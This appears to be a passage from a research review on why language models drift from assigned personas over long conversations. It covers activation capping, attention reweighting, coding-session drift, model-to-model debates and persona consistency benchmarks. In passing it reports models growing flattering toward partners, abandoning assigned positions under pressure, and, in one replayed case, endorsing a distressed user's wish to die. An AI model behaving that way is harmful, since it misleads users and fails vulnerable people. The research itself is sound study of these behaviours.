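Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If a reply's activation is at position 7, it is above the minimum, so the software leaves it unchanged. If it is at position 3, it is 2 below the minimum, so the software adds 2v to move it to 5. Lu and colleagues call this activation capping. It worked best when applied to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with τ near the Assistant's average position.

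Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. In a replayed conversation with a distressed user, the uncapped Llama endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version identified signs of serious distress. But the researchers used these same tests to choose the best of many settings, and none of the three models was among the strongest available. The 60% figure comes from single prompts that told the model to play a harmful character. The evidence that capping helps with drift in long conversations is a few case studies.

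### The same pull against an assigned character

That main result is a problem for anyone who wants the model to stay in an assigned role, because the cap reduced harm by keeping the model from fully becoming the character in its prompt. In one example, the prompt made Qwen an information broker who helps with insider trading. With the cap, Qwen still accepted the role but refused the unethical requests or redirected them. A capped model playing Ruth might sound like a helpful committee member from the first exchange.

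Qwen drifted out of the broker role even without the cap. Questions about the broker's background moved it away from the Assistant, but requests for explanations and practical advice moved it back. After enough of these requests, Qwen returned to its normal range on the axis. It had consistently answered earlier unethical questions, but it now refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns. This was only one conversation, and the role was villainous, but an engineer who asks Ruth how she would route the road is making the same kind of request that moved Qwen back toward the Assistant.

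There is evidence of the same pull inside the model. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) broke the activations of a small Gemma model into features, which are directions that often correspond to recognisable concepts or habits. They compared the model as itself (the Assistant), as four assigned personas (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and as a writer of short stories. After filtering, the Assistant shared 44 features with the personas at a middle layer, but only 7 with the stories.

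The researchers then amplified individual features. With one, the personas kept asking whether they could help but retained their own identities. With each of four others, the Assistant replaced the persona and began commenting on how it would play the part. Three of these four worked even after the persona had spoken. This suggests that the Assistant remains available underneath an assigned character, but the interventions were strong, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary conversation has the same effect.

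Pushing a model away from the Assistant doesn't reliably bring Ruth back, because it doesn't lead to any particular character. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally named the Alibaba laboratory that developed it. With a moderate push, it gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Stronger pushes often made the models' responses theatrical and mystical.

A designer would need a direction for Ruth herself. Lu and colleagues computed one for each of their characters but capped only the Assistant Axis. Maiya and colleagues steered models towards their 11 personas. The steered Llama and Gemma models resisted the order to stop role-playing much better than models given a system prompt, but steering was unreliable on Qwen. It was also hard to steer the models without exaggerating the persona. When a user said vaccines were a way for doctors to make money, the sarcastic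 Llama replied partly in capitals and joined more than twenty words with hyphens.

### Giving the persona more attention

A less drastic intervention leaves the persona in the prompt but changes how much influence it has. To produce each token, a model's attention mechanism gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Let π be the total weight on the system prompt. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, found that π dropped from one turn to the next, which they suspected was a cause of drift. Their remedy, split-softmax, raises it to a power:

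new share = π^k, with k between 0 and 1

The software then scales down the weights on all other text so that the total is still 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 0.04 becomes 0.2, and a share of 0.01 becomes 0.1. Leins and colleagues describe split-softmax as guaranteeing the system prompt a minimum share of attention, but the formula sets no minimum, so the new share keeps falling if the original does.

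Li and colleagues tested split-softmax on Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, in 16-turn conversations. Their benchmark contains instructions such as "Always reply in French", along with some about character. They compared split-softmax with repeating the system prompt before the user's messages. Both methods lowered the model's scores on a general knowledge test, so they compared the two at settings that lowered scores by similar amounts. Overall, split-softmax kept the model at least as faithful to its instructions, and it used no extra room in the context. But it did better in the early turns, while repetition did better in the later ones, which matter most for a long interaction.

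*Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) comes closer to a guarantee. The designer marks a passage and sets a target for its share of the model's attention, and the software raises that share when it falls below the target. If the target is too high, the output becomes incoherent.

Robinette and colleagues' later method, Instruction-Guided Attention, changes the mechanism further. According to Leins and colleagues, it gives instructions and the rest of the context separate pathways, so the two would not compete in the usual way. Robinette and colleagues report an improvement of up to 79%, but this is the best result among six remedies, some of which only repeat or summarise instructions, so it doesn't measure this method alone. Their tests cover rules about format and forbidden words, not characters.

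These methods could work with identity retrieval, since they strengthen text already in the prompt, but it would matter where the software puts the retrieved facts. In the example above, split-softmax cuts the attention on everything outside the system prompt from 0.96 to 0.8, so facts about Ruth retrieved into an ordinary message would lose influence.

### What it costs to change Ruth's mind

All of these methods need access to the model's weights or activations, or at least a developer who offers training as a service. Someone who runs Ruth on a closed model can change her prompt but can't cap the model's activations. Leins and colleagues point out that many research groups also can't afford to train models.

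The amount of training needed per persona varies. Maiya and colleagues trained each persona separately on each model, for 33 runs in all. Each run produced an adapter, a comparatively small set of extra weights, so a designer can keep one base model and load a different adapter for each character. Abdulhai and colleagues needed only one run for each role, because their model still receives the persona as text.

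Retrieval's clearest advantage is that it makes a persona easier to edit. Suppose the county moves the bypass off Ruth's land and she stops opposing it. In an identity graph, changing one triplet is enough for the next search to return her new opinion. Character training requires rewriting the constitution, generating new examples and training again, and nobody can check that the old opinion is gone by reading the weights.

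Researchers can still examine a trained character by experiment. Maiya and colleagues told their models to choose silently between two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, and had a judge guess from each reply which trait the model had chosen. The guesses over 25,000 replies showed which of about 150 traits each model preferred. This method is good for detecting that a persona has become less arrogant, but it wouldn't reveal a specific opinion, such as what Ruth thinks about a road.

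Training can also add details that nobody wrote. When the nonchalant Llama described itself, it made up a new meaning for its name, "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The researchers trained it on such descriptions because they wanted it to fill in details beyond the constitution. Platnick and colleagues' Bob acquired an invented childhood in a similar way, but his original persona was still stored, so a designer could put it back in the prompt.

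Unusual opinions may also be hard to preserve. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) argues that personas in prompts fade, while ordinary training smooths away quirks, such as a climate activist's support for nuclear power. Their system keeps a person's written backstory in the input, but also adds a learned numerical summary of it and trains small adapters for the task. Across three small models, it correctly predicted 38% to 41% of the answers given by survey respondents who weren't in the training data, compared with 27% to 29% for the same models with only a simple prompt. That is a real gain, but the system still got most answers wrong. The test also didn't measure whether a character lasts through a long conversation, and the main comparisons didn't include retrieval.

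A more obvious combination would be to train what stays the same into the model and retrieve what may change. Ruth's bluntness could go into an adapter, for example, while her opinion of the bypass stays in the graph. Abdulhai and colleagues' training could also help, since a model that follows persona text more closely should make better use of retrieved facts.

The risk is that the two versions of Ruth will conflict. Maiya and colleagues count it as a success that their characters persist when a user tells them to stop. If training has also fixed Ruth's opposition to the road, the same persistence could make the model ignore the edited triplet and keep opposing a bypass that no longer crosses her field.

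## Whether long dialogues make models forget their persona

Identity retrieval makes the most sense if models drift because they forget their persona. If the agent playing Ruth has forgotten that she opposes the bypass, putting that fact back into the prompt should fix the problem. Repeating the fact may not help much if the agent still has it but something else is shaping its replies.

A model can literally lose its persona, as happened when a software fault removed Paul's from the system prompt in Fraile Navarro's study. In an ordinary chat, though, the persona stays in the context, so it can only lose influence. Leins and colleagues list three reasons from recent research: the model pays less attention to the system prompt, it returns to its default behaviour, or it gives the user the agreeable answer. A fourth possibility is that the model copies the style of the conversation so far.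 These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What drift should look like | What retrieval should do |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to early text decays | It grows with the length of the conversation, whatever the subject | Work well, because it puts the persona close to the next reply |
| The model reverts to the default assistant | It always leads to the same polite helper, and requests for help speed it up | Help only if the retrieved text outweighs a trained habit |
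| The model imitates the conversation | It leads to whatever style fills the context, even away from the Assistant | Help a little, though removing old replies might help more |
| The model yields to the other speaker | It leads to the partner's views and manner | Remind the model of its opinion, which it may still give up |

Ruth's case fits all four causes. By the fortieth exchange her description is far back in the context, the default assistant writes polite committee prose, her latest replies were polite, and the engineer would like her to cooperate. The causes can also reinforce one another. To separate them, researchers have to vary the length, the subject, the text or the partner and keep the rest the same.

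### Early findings

In 2024, Li and colleagues had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other, each with its own instruction. For example, one might be told to reply in French and the other to be very joyful. At each round, they replaced the partner's message with a test question and scored the answer with a short program, such as one that estimated how likely the answer was to be in French. Across 200 conversations, the models followed their instructions noticeably less within eight rounds.

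They also began to follow their partner's instruction. The French speaker saw only its partner's joyful messages, not the instruction to be joyful, so this looks more like imitation than forgetting.

Li and colleagues nevertheless suspected attention decay and measured it in a smaller model, Llama 2 7B. The system prompt's share of the model's attention stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between replies, after the partner's text was added. If the model had spread its attention evenly, the share would have shrunk a little with every token, so the source of the added text seems to matter as well as its length. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they showed only that drift and attention decay occur together.

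Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, reported that larger models drift more. They tested nine models by having pairs of agents discuss 36 personal questions from a psychology experiment on how strangers become close. After every 12 questions, the agents filled in questionnaires covering 40 aspects of personality, relationships, motivation and emotion. Choi and colleagues counted an aspect as stable if it showed no statistically significant change. The smallest Llama 3.1 model had 23 stable aspects, while the two larger ones had only 6 and 7.

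The small models were stable partly because they often declined to take part, answering that they were AIs. The larger ones joined in and made up memories and feelings, which then became part of the context for later answers. The models had no assigned persona, so forgetting one can't explain this drift.

Choi and colleagues then gave personas to two of the models that had drifted most. Depending on the kind of persona, the largest Llama went from 7 stable aspects to 10 or 16, and GPT-4o went from 5 to 2 or 6, so a persona in the prompt did not guarantee stability.

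### A hundred rounds in character

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested assigned personas more directly. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including Michael Scott from *The Office* and the vampire Lestat, for more than 100 rounds. Each model's longest dialogue was between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, which fit within its context window. The persona stayed in the system prompt throughout.

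In one kind of dialogue, the user interviewed the character ("What is your favorite book or author?"). In the other, the user made the kind of requests people make of a chatbot ("Could I have a recipe for shortbread?"). The researchers fixed the user's messages in advance, and the user never argued with the character or tried to win it over, so persuasion did not cause the drift.

An LLM judge rated every reply for the character's knowledge and style, and for whether the model stayed in the role. When the user made ordinary requests, the ratings had fallen significantly by round 7 and did not recover. In the interviews, the ratings were significantly lower only in the final rounds. The gap between the two kinds of dialogue remained when the researchers compared dialogues with the same number of tokens.

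If length alone caused drift, the two kinds of dialogue should have declined similarly. Reversion to the default assistant explains the difference better, since the Assistant is trained to handle requests such as recipes. Imitation also explains it, because the model copies its earlier replies, which are in the character's voice in an interview but can read like any chatbot's when the user asks for a recipe.

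Another test in the same study is more consistent with attention decay. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points and added new questions about the character's life and expertise, using the same questions for both kinds of dialogue. The answers got worse in both, with no significant difference between them. Talking as Lestat for a hundred rounds apparently didn't preserve the model's answers about him any better than discussing recipes and travel plans for as long.

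As the models drifted, their scores on a standard personality test moved away from the character's and towards those of the same model with no persona. The researchers also used software to find wording patterns that distinguished replies with a persona from replies without one, such as "Magnificent" when Gemini played the boastful hunter Gaston, or "As an AI" when it had no persona. By the final round, the software found 41% fewer of these patterns.

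Refusals changed in the same way. At the start, Gemma 3 27B playing Lestat answered a question about causing someone pain with remarks about pressure points. After 102 rounds of interview, it refused to answer. If the model were only imitating the preceding text, we would expect it to refuse less, because it had played a vampire throughout the conversation. The default assistant's behavior seems able to return when a question calls for it, even if the preceding text is in character. In this case, the drift made the model safer but less like Lestat.

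Larger models drifted less in this study, the reverse of what Choi and colleagues found. The two results may be compatible, since a larger model may be better both at following a written character and at inventing one when it isn't given one. Even the largest models in the later study drifted significantly.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest a possible remedy that keeps the persona description in the prompt and retrieves only the parts of the earlier dialogue relevant to the current question. Identity retrieval instead selects parts of the persona. Their approach would make sense if the accumulated conversation is the problem, but they didn't test it.

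Models can maintain a persona through long text. *ANIMASK* (2026) had six models play characters in simulated story worlds. With a written persona, the models averaged between 87 and 96 out of 100 for the character's knowledge, relationships and traits, and the typical score stayed flat throughout the story. Without one, they inferred the character from the story so far and drifted from it as the transcript grew. The study excluded characters that failed a check on whether the persona was having an effect, which may make the remaining ones look steadier than usual. A story also repeatedly prompts the model to play the character, as an interview does but a recipe request doesn't.

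### Real coding sessions and meaningless text

Testing whether length alone causes drift requires a control text that is equally long but empty of content, and *ContextEcho* includes one. The study collected 57 sessions, each with between 28 and 2,484 user turns, from 29 people who had used Claude Code or Codex CLI, programs in which a model reads files, writes code and runs it. These agents had no assigned character like Ruth, so the study measured drift from the default assistant and is only indirect evidence about assigned personas.

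At set points, the software asked an unrelated question, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", in a temporary copy of the session so that the question couldn't affect the original. The software also asked the same question after meaningless filler text that matched the session's length and pattern of turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how assistant-like each answer was from 0 to 3. An answer that disclaimed personal preferences scored 3, and one that simply chose Python and praised it scored 0.

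drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the real session, for a gap of 0.83.

The researchers gave 23 models the same 9,643-step session and questioned nearly all of them at 12 points during it. The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 models. Opus 4.1 barely drifted, with a gap of −0.05, and one small model from Cohere became slightly more assistant-like. Length can't account for the gaps, because the filler was as long as the real text.

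The timing doesn't suggest gradual forgetting either. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single step. Sonnet 4.6 had almost none at step 5 but reached 0.68 by step 25. In tests of the newer Sonnet 5 across all 57 sessions, the gap was slightly smaller in the last third of a session than in the first. The main tests used stretches of about 30,000 characters, which could have hidden a slow build-up, but a repeat with full sessions found that the gap did not grow.

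Drift in other settings can come later. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026), agents talking with older adults strayed from their assigned task in 160 of 449 sessions. In the sessions on physical wellness, the share of turns that strayed rose from 3% in the first tenth to a peak of 38% about two-thirds of the way through. These agents drifted from a task rather than a persona, but it is also hard to explain by length alone why their drift peaked before the end.

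Coding programs regularly compact their context by replacing older material with a summary. If the assistant's manner faded because the context grew long, compaction should restore it. Over 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of only −0.03. This is also slight evidence against imitation as the explanation, because compaction removes many of the replies a model might copy. But if one step can change a model's manner, a summary and a few recent messages may be enough to maintain the change.

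Other controls support the imitation explanation. Shuffled text from the session and text from unrelated sessions both had almost the same effect as the original session, so the models were responding to real coding work in general rather than to one user's arguments or friendliness. Claude Code sessions caused about twice as much drift as Codex sessions in the same model, as expected if models imitate what they read.

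All 23 models in *ContextEcho* read a session that Claude had conducted. Imitation was especially likely because most of them were continuing another model's conversation as if it were their own. The paper doesn't show how far each model would have drifted in a session it had conducted itself.

Among six models that drifted, the average gap was largest for questions about themselves as coders (0.61) and about their relationship with the user, such as "Are we friends?" (0.63). The gap was only 0.09 for direct questions such as "Who are you?" The models could still identify themselves, so the change was mainly in their manner and their willingness to express preferences.

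Reversion to the default assistant can't explain drift that starts at the default. This drift is also in some tension with Lu and colleagues' finding that models stay close to the Assistant during coding. But they measured internal activity, which may not match what a user sees. When *ContextEcho* pushed Qwen's activity back towards the Assistant, its internal position recovered but its answers became no more assistant-like.

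### How large the shift is depends on the judge

Sonnet 5's average gap across the 57 sessions was 0.17 with the Claude judge and −0.12 with a GPT judge. The negative gap would mean that coding made the model more assistant-like. The combined estimate from five judges was 0.04, about 1% of the scale. These scores make it hard to tell whether Sonnet 5 drifted at all.

The ranking of the models is more reliable. Every judge found more drift in Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. The open model Qwen3-32B had a gap of 0.47 and drifted in all 57 sessions.

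*ContextEcho* also included a test that didn't rely on the judge's scores. The software asked for one command with no introduction or formatting. After the main coding session, the four older Claude models typically wrote between two and eight times as much as they did after filler. Newer models often passed strict format tests even after a long session.

In September 2026, the researchers added three recent models, tested on ten sessions:

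| Model | Drift gap |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6 | 0.01 |

Opus 5 drifted more than every earlier model, and its gap is far larger than the disagreement between judges over Sonnet 5. The gap for Fable 5.1 is less certain because it is about the same size as the one that other judges disputed for Sonnet 5. Some newer models still drift, and two models from the same company can differ greatly.

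### A reminder of 78 tokens

*ContextEcho* also tests whether an "anchor" of two user messages, each followed by a scripted reply, can reverse the drift. One message contains the reminder "You are an AI assistant. You don't have aesthetic preferences" and two similar statements. The other contains a request for commands on a single line and an example of the format. Together they come to about 78 tokens.

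The researchers compared the anchor with placebos, exchanges of the same shape about something unrelated to identity. They also tried repeating the anchor's instructions, without the demonstration, before the session and again just before the question. These are Sonnet 5's average scores over ten sessions:

| What the software inserted | Score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebo: headings for notes | 1.90 |
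| Placebo: unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo: short numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Anchor | 2.91 |
| Anchor's instructions, given twice | 2.99 |

The placebos, which didn't mention identity, produced between a quarter and nearly half of the anchor's gain. Part of the anchor's effect is therefore a general reset, in which any new, orderly exchange interrupts the manner the model had picked up. For output format, the reset seems to account for the whole effect. Sonnet 5 met a set of strict format requirements 82% of the time with nothing inserted, 90% with the anchor and 89% with the unit conversions. This would be expected if the model imitates earlier examples, since the newest ones compete with the older ones.

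The content also mattered for manner. The anchor still worked about 100 messages later, but restating the session's original goal had lost most of its effect by then. On several older Claude models, the identity sentence alone, about 30 tokens long, was enough.

The researchers describe the anchor as restoring the assistant's original manner, but it seems to impose a stricter one. Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.47 after filler and 3.00 with the anchor. Opus 4.1 hadn't drifted, yet the anchor raised its score from 0.93 to 2.77. The anchor also nearly gives away the answers. It states that the model has no aesthetic preferences, and one test question asks what kind of code the model finds most beautiful.

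This is somewhat encouraging for identity retrieval, because it shows that a sentence or two late in a long context can change how a model behaves, and that the change can last. But the anchor named the exact behaviour the researchers were testing. For Ruth, the equivalent would be a reminder that she doesn't thank consultants, and a search by subject tends to miss that kind of trait.

### When two models talk

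Ruth's trouble began with another speaker, so debates between models match her case more closely than coding sessions, which contain many files and error messages but little argument. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one model assigned to support a statement and the other to oppose it. The system prompt gave each model its role and some reasons for it.

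When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation tended to end in a style characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. This also happened when neither copy had a side to defend. These endpoints ("attractors" in the study) support the idea that a model has habits it returns to, although the habits differ between models and are more specific than being a helpful assistant.

The study then paired different models and measured how far each moved towards its partner's usual endpoint. Each final reply becomes a vector. Let a be where model A ends up when it debates itself, b where model B ends up when it debates itself, and m where A ends up when it debates B:

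pull on A = (m − a) · (b − a) / |b − a|²

A pull of 0 means that A hasn't moved towards B, and 1 means that A has moved as far as B's usual endpoint. Suppose a is (0, 0), b is (10, 0) and m is (4, 8). The pull is 40/100, or 0.4, so A has gone 40% of the way towards B. It has also moved 8 units sideways, which is 80% of the distance between a and b.

The real averages were similar. The pull ranged from 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano, and the sideways movement was around 80% for every model. Partners influence each other unequally, but much of the movement is toward neither model's usual endpoint.

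Models picked up some recognisable habits from their partners. Haiku often comments on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do the same. Models paired with GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5 became more flattering. Haiku was the model least influenced by its partners in these debates, but it was among those that drifted most in the coding sessions, so resisting a partner's influence and staying consistent over a long task seem to be different abilities.

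The assigned positions are the closest parallel to Ruth's opposition to the bypass. Each agent filled in a questionnaire about its stance after every turn. The Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutrality whichever side they were on. In some cases, GPT agents assigned to oppose a statement became more supportive of it. Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout.

Yielding to the partner explains why many models softened, but not why Grok didn't. The models may have differed because of what each would say without a role. Grok also leaned towards support when it had no side to defend, so its own leanings may have kept it steady as much as the assigned role did. If so, a persona is most likely to drift when its opinions conflict with the model's own. A model that tends to favour compromise on new roads would then be a poor choice for Ruth, even with good retrieval.

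### Which explanations hold up

No single explanation covers all these results, partly because researchers use "drift" for several different changes. Attention decay is the weakest as a complete explanation, because conversations of equal length produced very different amounts of drift, and well-defined characters stayed intact in stories. It may still contribute when a model has to answer from the details of its persona, since those answers got worse in both kinds of long dialogue. Retrieval should help most with these answers, because it can put the relevant details next to the question.

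When an assigned character drifts while doing ordinary work, such as giving recipes or helping to plan a road, the best explanation is that the model reverts to the default assistant. Retrieval would then have to supply the character's manner as well as facts whenever the user asks for help. When the default assistant itself changes during a coding session, imitation is the best explanation. A reminder can work in that case too. An unrelated exchange can also work, though less well, and clearing old replies from the context may be worth trying.

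When an agent gives up an opinion in an argument, the most plausible cause is that it yielded to the other speaker, although the debates can't cleanly separate this from the effect of the model's own leanings. None of these studies tested whether retrieving the opinion before each reply would stop the agent from yielding.

Ruth probably has more than one of these problems. Her courteous paragraphs look like the default assistant's style, reinforced by her own earlier replies, while her offer to chair the working group looks like a concession to the engineer. If her whole persona is already in the system prompt, she hasn't forgotten it in either case. But the software for an agent built like those in Smallville may leave the persona out of the prompt altogether. The agent then lacks the facts about who it is, and retrieval supplies them.

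## Whether recalling a persona means acting on it

Even if the search returns Ruth's opposition to the bypass every time the engineer speaks, the model still has to act on it by refusing. The direct tests can't show whether it does, because an agent can score well on their recall quiz and keyword count by repeating text it has just read.

### Describing symptoms and showing them

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, measured both how models described themselves and how they behaved in the same conversations. They assigned seven models personas with strong, moderate or weak ADHD symptoms, or no persona, and had each model describe a working day to a neutral partner. The 1,370 conversations each ran for 18 turns. After turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in an ADHD questionnaire about itself. Three LLM judges, which hadn't seen the persona, filled in the observer's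 version from the conversation so far. Both versions are scored from 0 to 36.

| Persona | Who rated it | Turn 6 | Turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong symptoms | The model itself | 28.2 | 28.4 |
| Strong symptoms | The judges | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate symptoms | The model itself | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| Moderate symptoms | The judges | 13.2 | 10.8 |

The models' accounts of themselves hardly changed, but the symptoms visible to the judges faded. With strong symptoms, the judges' score fell by 5.5 points for GPT-5.1 and by 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 20 separate one-off narratives, the judges' average ratings agreed almost perfectly with those of five psychologists. But the judges agreed less with one another as the conversations grew longer, and they may rate a long transcript differently from a short one.

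A later study by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues avoided that last problem by having the judges rate only the latest three exchanges. It covered 3,952 conversations of nine exchanges each, with five models, mostly newer versions from the same families. In half of the conversations, a partner model asked open questions about the student's or employee's day. In the other half, the software asked fixed questions about three situations, which for students were a long lecture, group work and homework. The judges' ratings of students with strong symptoms fell by 4.0 points in the open conversations but only 0.1 in the scripted ones. These students' self-reports changed by at most 0.1 in either condition.

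The scripted conversations are partly a test of recall, so they don't establish that a good script keeps a model in character. One of the fixed questions to the student, about a lecture, is "Describe your inner experience and your behavior", which comes close to a direct request for the persona. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also suggest that the decline in the open conversations may have occurred simply because the talk moved away from subjects that bring out ADHD symptoms.

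On either reading, the models could still describe their persona at the end, so missing facts weren't the problem. A search for the description would have returned information they already had. It could still have helped, since Leins and colleagues' students briefly showed more symptoms after the software repeated their persona.

Self-report scores also failed to distinguish models with a moderate ADHD persona from models with almost no persona. In one-off narratives about a school day, models told only "You are a student" rated themselves 18.2 on average, and models assigned moderate symptoms rated themselves 18.0. The judges rated the two groups 4.4 and 16.6, though part of that difference arose because the task told the second group to show ADHD in the story.

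### Traits and choices

Ruth failed by giving way to the engineer. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested that kind of behaviour directly in *The Personality Illusion*. They asked 12 models to respond to moral dilemmas with no correct answer, then presented each dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion and recorded whether the model changed its answer.

Telling the models to be agreeable strongly raised how agreeable they rated themselves (a regression coefficient of 3.95) but had no detectable effect on how often they switched (0.03, p = 0.67). The two coefficients may be on different scales, so their ratio means little. The models' self-rated traits also predicted their behaviour poorly when no persona was assigned. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction that psychologists find in people, compared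 with the 50% expected by chance.

This result gives reason to doubt that the sentence "Ruth is stubborn" will make an agent stubborn, but it doesn't test this directly. If the models already switched often, an agreeable persona could not have made them switch much more. A stubborn persona would have been more informative. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and the largest Qwen model did much better than the rest, with 82% of its links in the same direction as in humans.

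Some evidence suggests that richer material about a persona improves more than just recall. *MemoryForge* (2026) gives agents an invented life history instead of a short description. On PersonaGym, a benchmark that questions personas about a range of situations, these agents had the best overall score with both models tested. They did especially well at choosing actions that suited the persona and at explaining those choices. They did slightly worse at avoiding toxic replies, which the researchers attribute to a conflict between playing a character fully and responding safely. But the agents' answers about what they would do don't show whether they would act that way late in a long, friendly conversation.

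### From the persona's text to a reply

Between reading a persona and acting on it, several things can go wrong. Wang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Driven Role-Playing*, try to measure them separately. Their benchmark, MRBench, takes characters from ten English and six Chinese novels and divides role-play into four abilities:

- Anchoring means playing the persona as written. One test gives the character a different name and checks whether the reply stays the same. If it changes, the model was relying on what it already knew about a famous name.
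- Selecting means using the part of the persona that fits the situation. One test reverses that part and compares the replies. If Ruth's persona said that she welcomes officials, and her reply to the engineer barely changed, the model wasn't using that part.
- Bounding means keeping to what the character could know. One test asks about something outside that knowledge, such as a later event in the plot, and checks whether the model gives it away.
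- Enacting means turning all this into a reply. One test rates how natural and fitting the reply sounds.

Each ability has two metrics. GPT-4.1-mini scores every reply from 1 to 10, and the researchers adjusted its scores to match those of one bilingual human rater.

They also propose MRPrompt, a way of writing personas that divides them into a summary, core traits and "facets". Each facet describes how the character behaves in a particular situation and lists phrases that should cue it. One of Ruth's facets might be that she answers visiting officials briefly and keeps them standing in the yard, with "route" and "consultation" as cues. The prompt then tells the model to go through the four abilities in order.

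MRPrompt uses no external store. All the facets are in the prompt, and the model does the searching as it reads. It therefore tests whether a model can use a persona it has in front of it, which is what identity retrieval also depends on once its search has finished. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, averaged over both metrics and both languages:

| Ability | Ordinary persona summary | MRPrompt |
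|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 8.07 | 8.43 |
| Selecting | 8.42 | 8.44 |
| Bounding | 7.84 | 7.85 |
| Enacting | 7.45 | 7.76 |
| Average | 7.95 | 8.12 |

The average does not show that the format, which was designed to help the model pick the right facet, made it worse at doing so in English. On the test that reverses part of the persona, the model's English score fell from 8.03 to 7.56, while its Chinese score rose from 8.60 to 8.99.

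Enacting improved by 0.31 points in this model but selecting improved by only 0.02, so better selection can't explain much of the better enacting. Wang and colleagues nevertheless say that their experiments confirm that better use of memory directly improves replies. Their evidence is a correlation of r = 0.35 between the combined scores for anchoring, selecting and bounding and the score for enacting. This means the three earlier abilities account for about 12% of the variation in enacting (r² = 0.12). Part of that link may exist because capable models do well at everything, or because one judge gave all the scores.

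Reorganising the persona, one part of MRPrompt, raised the average scores of two small models by 0.12 and 0.18 points. The instructions for searching the persona, used alone, raised them by 0.08 and 0.01. On the much larger Qwen3-Max, the whole method made no difference (8.08 without it and 8.07 with it). The gains are small, and each comes from a single run. MRBench doesn't measure drift, because each item requires only one reply.

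An external search adds a difficulty that MRPrompt avoids. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), a review of social simulations, notes that similarity in meaning doesn't show which facts matter most to a role or which commitments should last. Ruth's promise to her father never to sell the field might matter more to her than anything that resembles the engineer's map.

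### Fifty questions

*PICON* (Kim, Im et al., 2026) uses language models as interrogators, following a method from a declassified CIA report on how the Hungarian secret police exposed false identities. A police interrogator asked connected questions about a suspect's life, checked the answers against outside facts, and later asked for the same story again.

A session has 50 turns and opens with ten questions on topics such as year of birth, work and children. Each of the next 40 questions builds on earlier answers. For example, an agent that says it teaches computer science at Berkeley may have to give the exact course code. The software then searches the web for the course and asks the agent to confirm that it meant this one. At the end, the software repeats the ten opening questions.

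A chain of questions can expose contradictions that appear only when three or more answers are compared together. One agent gave its spouse's full legal name, then said that a person of that name had died in 2004, then dated its marriage certificate to 2018. Any two of these statements are compatible, but all three together are not. The line-to-line measure used by Abdulhai and colleagues compares only two lines at a time, so it would miss this contradiction.

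Kim and colleagues tested eight persona systems, with ten personas from each, and put 63 people through the same interview. PICON gives three scores. Internal consistency combines a, the share of turns without a contradiction, and b, the share with a substantive answer:

internal consistency = 2ab / (a + b)

External consistency combines, in the same way, the share of checkable claims that information on the web didn't refute and the share of turns that contained a checkable claim. Retest consistency is the share of opening questions that got the same answer when repeated at the end.

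| Who answered | No contradiction | Substantive answers | Internal | External | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron Personas | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Character.ai | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| DeepPersona | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Descriptive Personas | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
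| Twin 2K 500 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

(The scores are averages over individuals, so the first two columns don't combine exactly into the third.)

No system matched people on all three scores together. People did only moderately well on external consistency because there is little information online about most private lives. Their retest scores were imperfect partly because some replied that they had already answered the question. The participants were volunteers recruited through acquaintances, many of them Korean, so they are a rough standard of comparison.

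### Consistent because evasive

Consistent LLM, the model that Abdulhai and colleagues trained to stay in character, contradicted itself slightly less often than people did. But it gave a substantive answer on only a fifth of its turns, and many of its replies were unrelated to the question. An agent that declines to answer every question never contradicts itself, so it would get a perfect score on a measure that counts only contradictions. PICON's formula also counts substantive answers, so an agent with no contradictions and one substantive answer in five scores 2 × 1 × 0.2 / 1.2, or 0.33.

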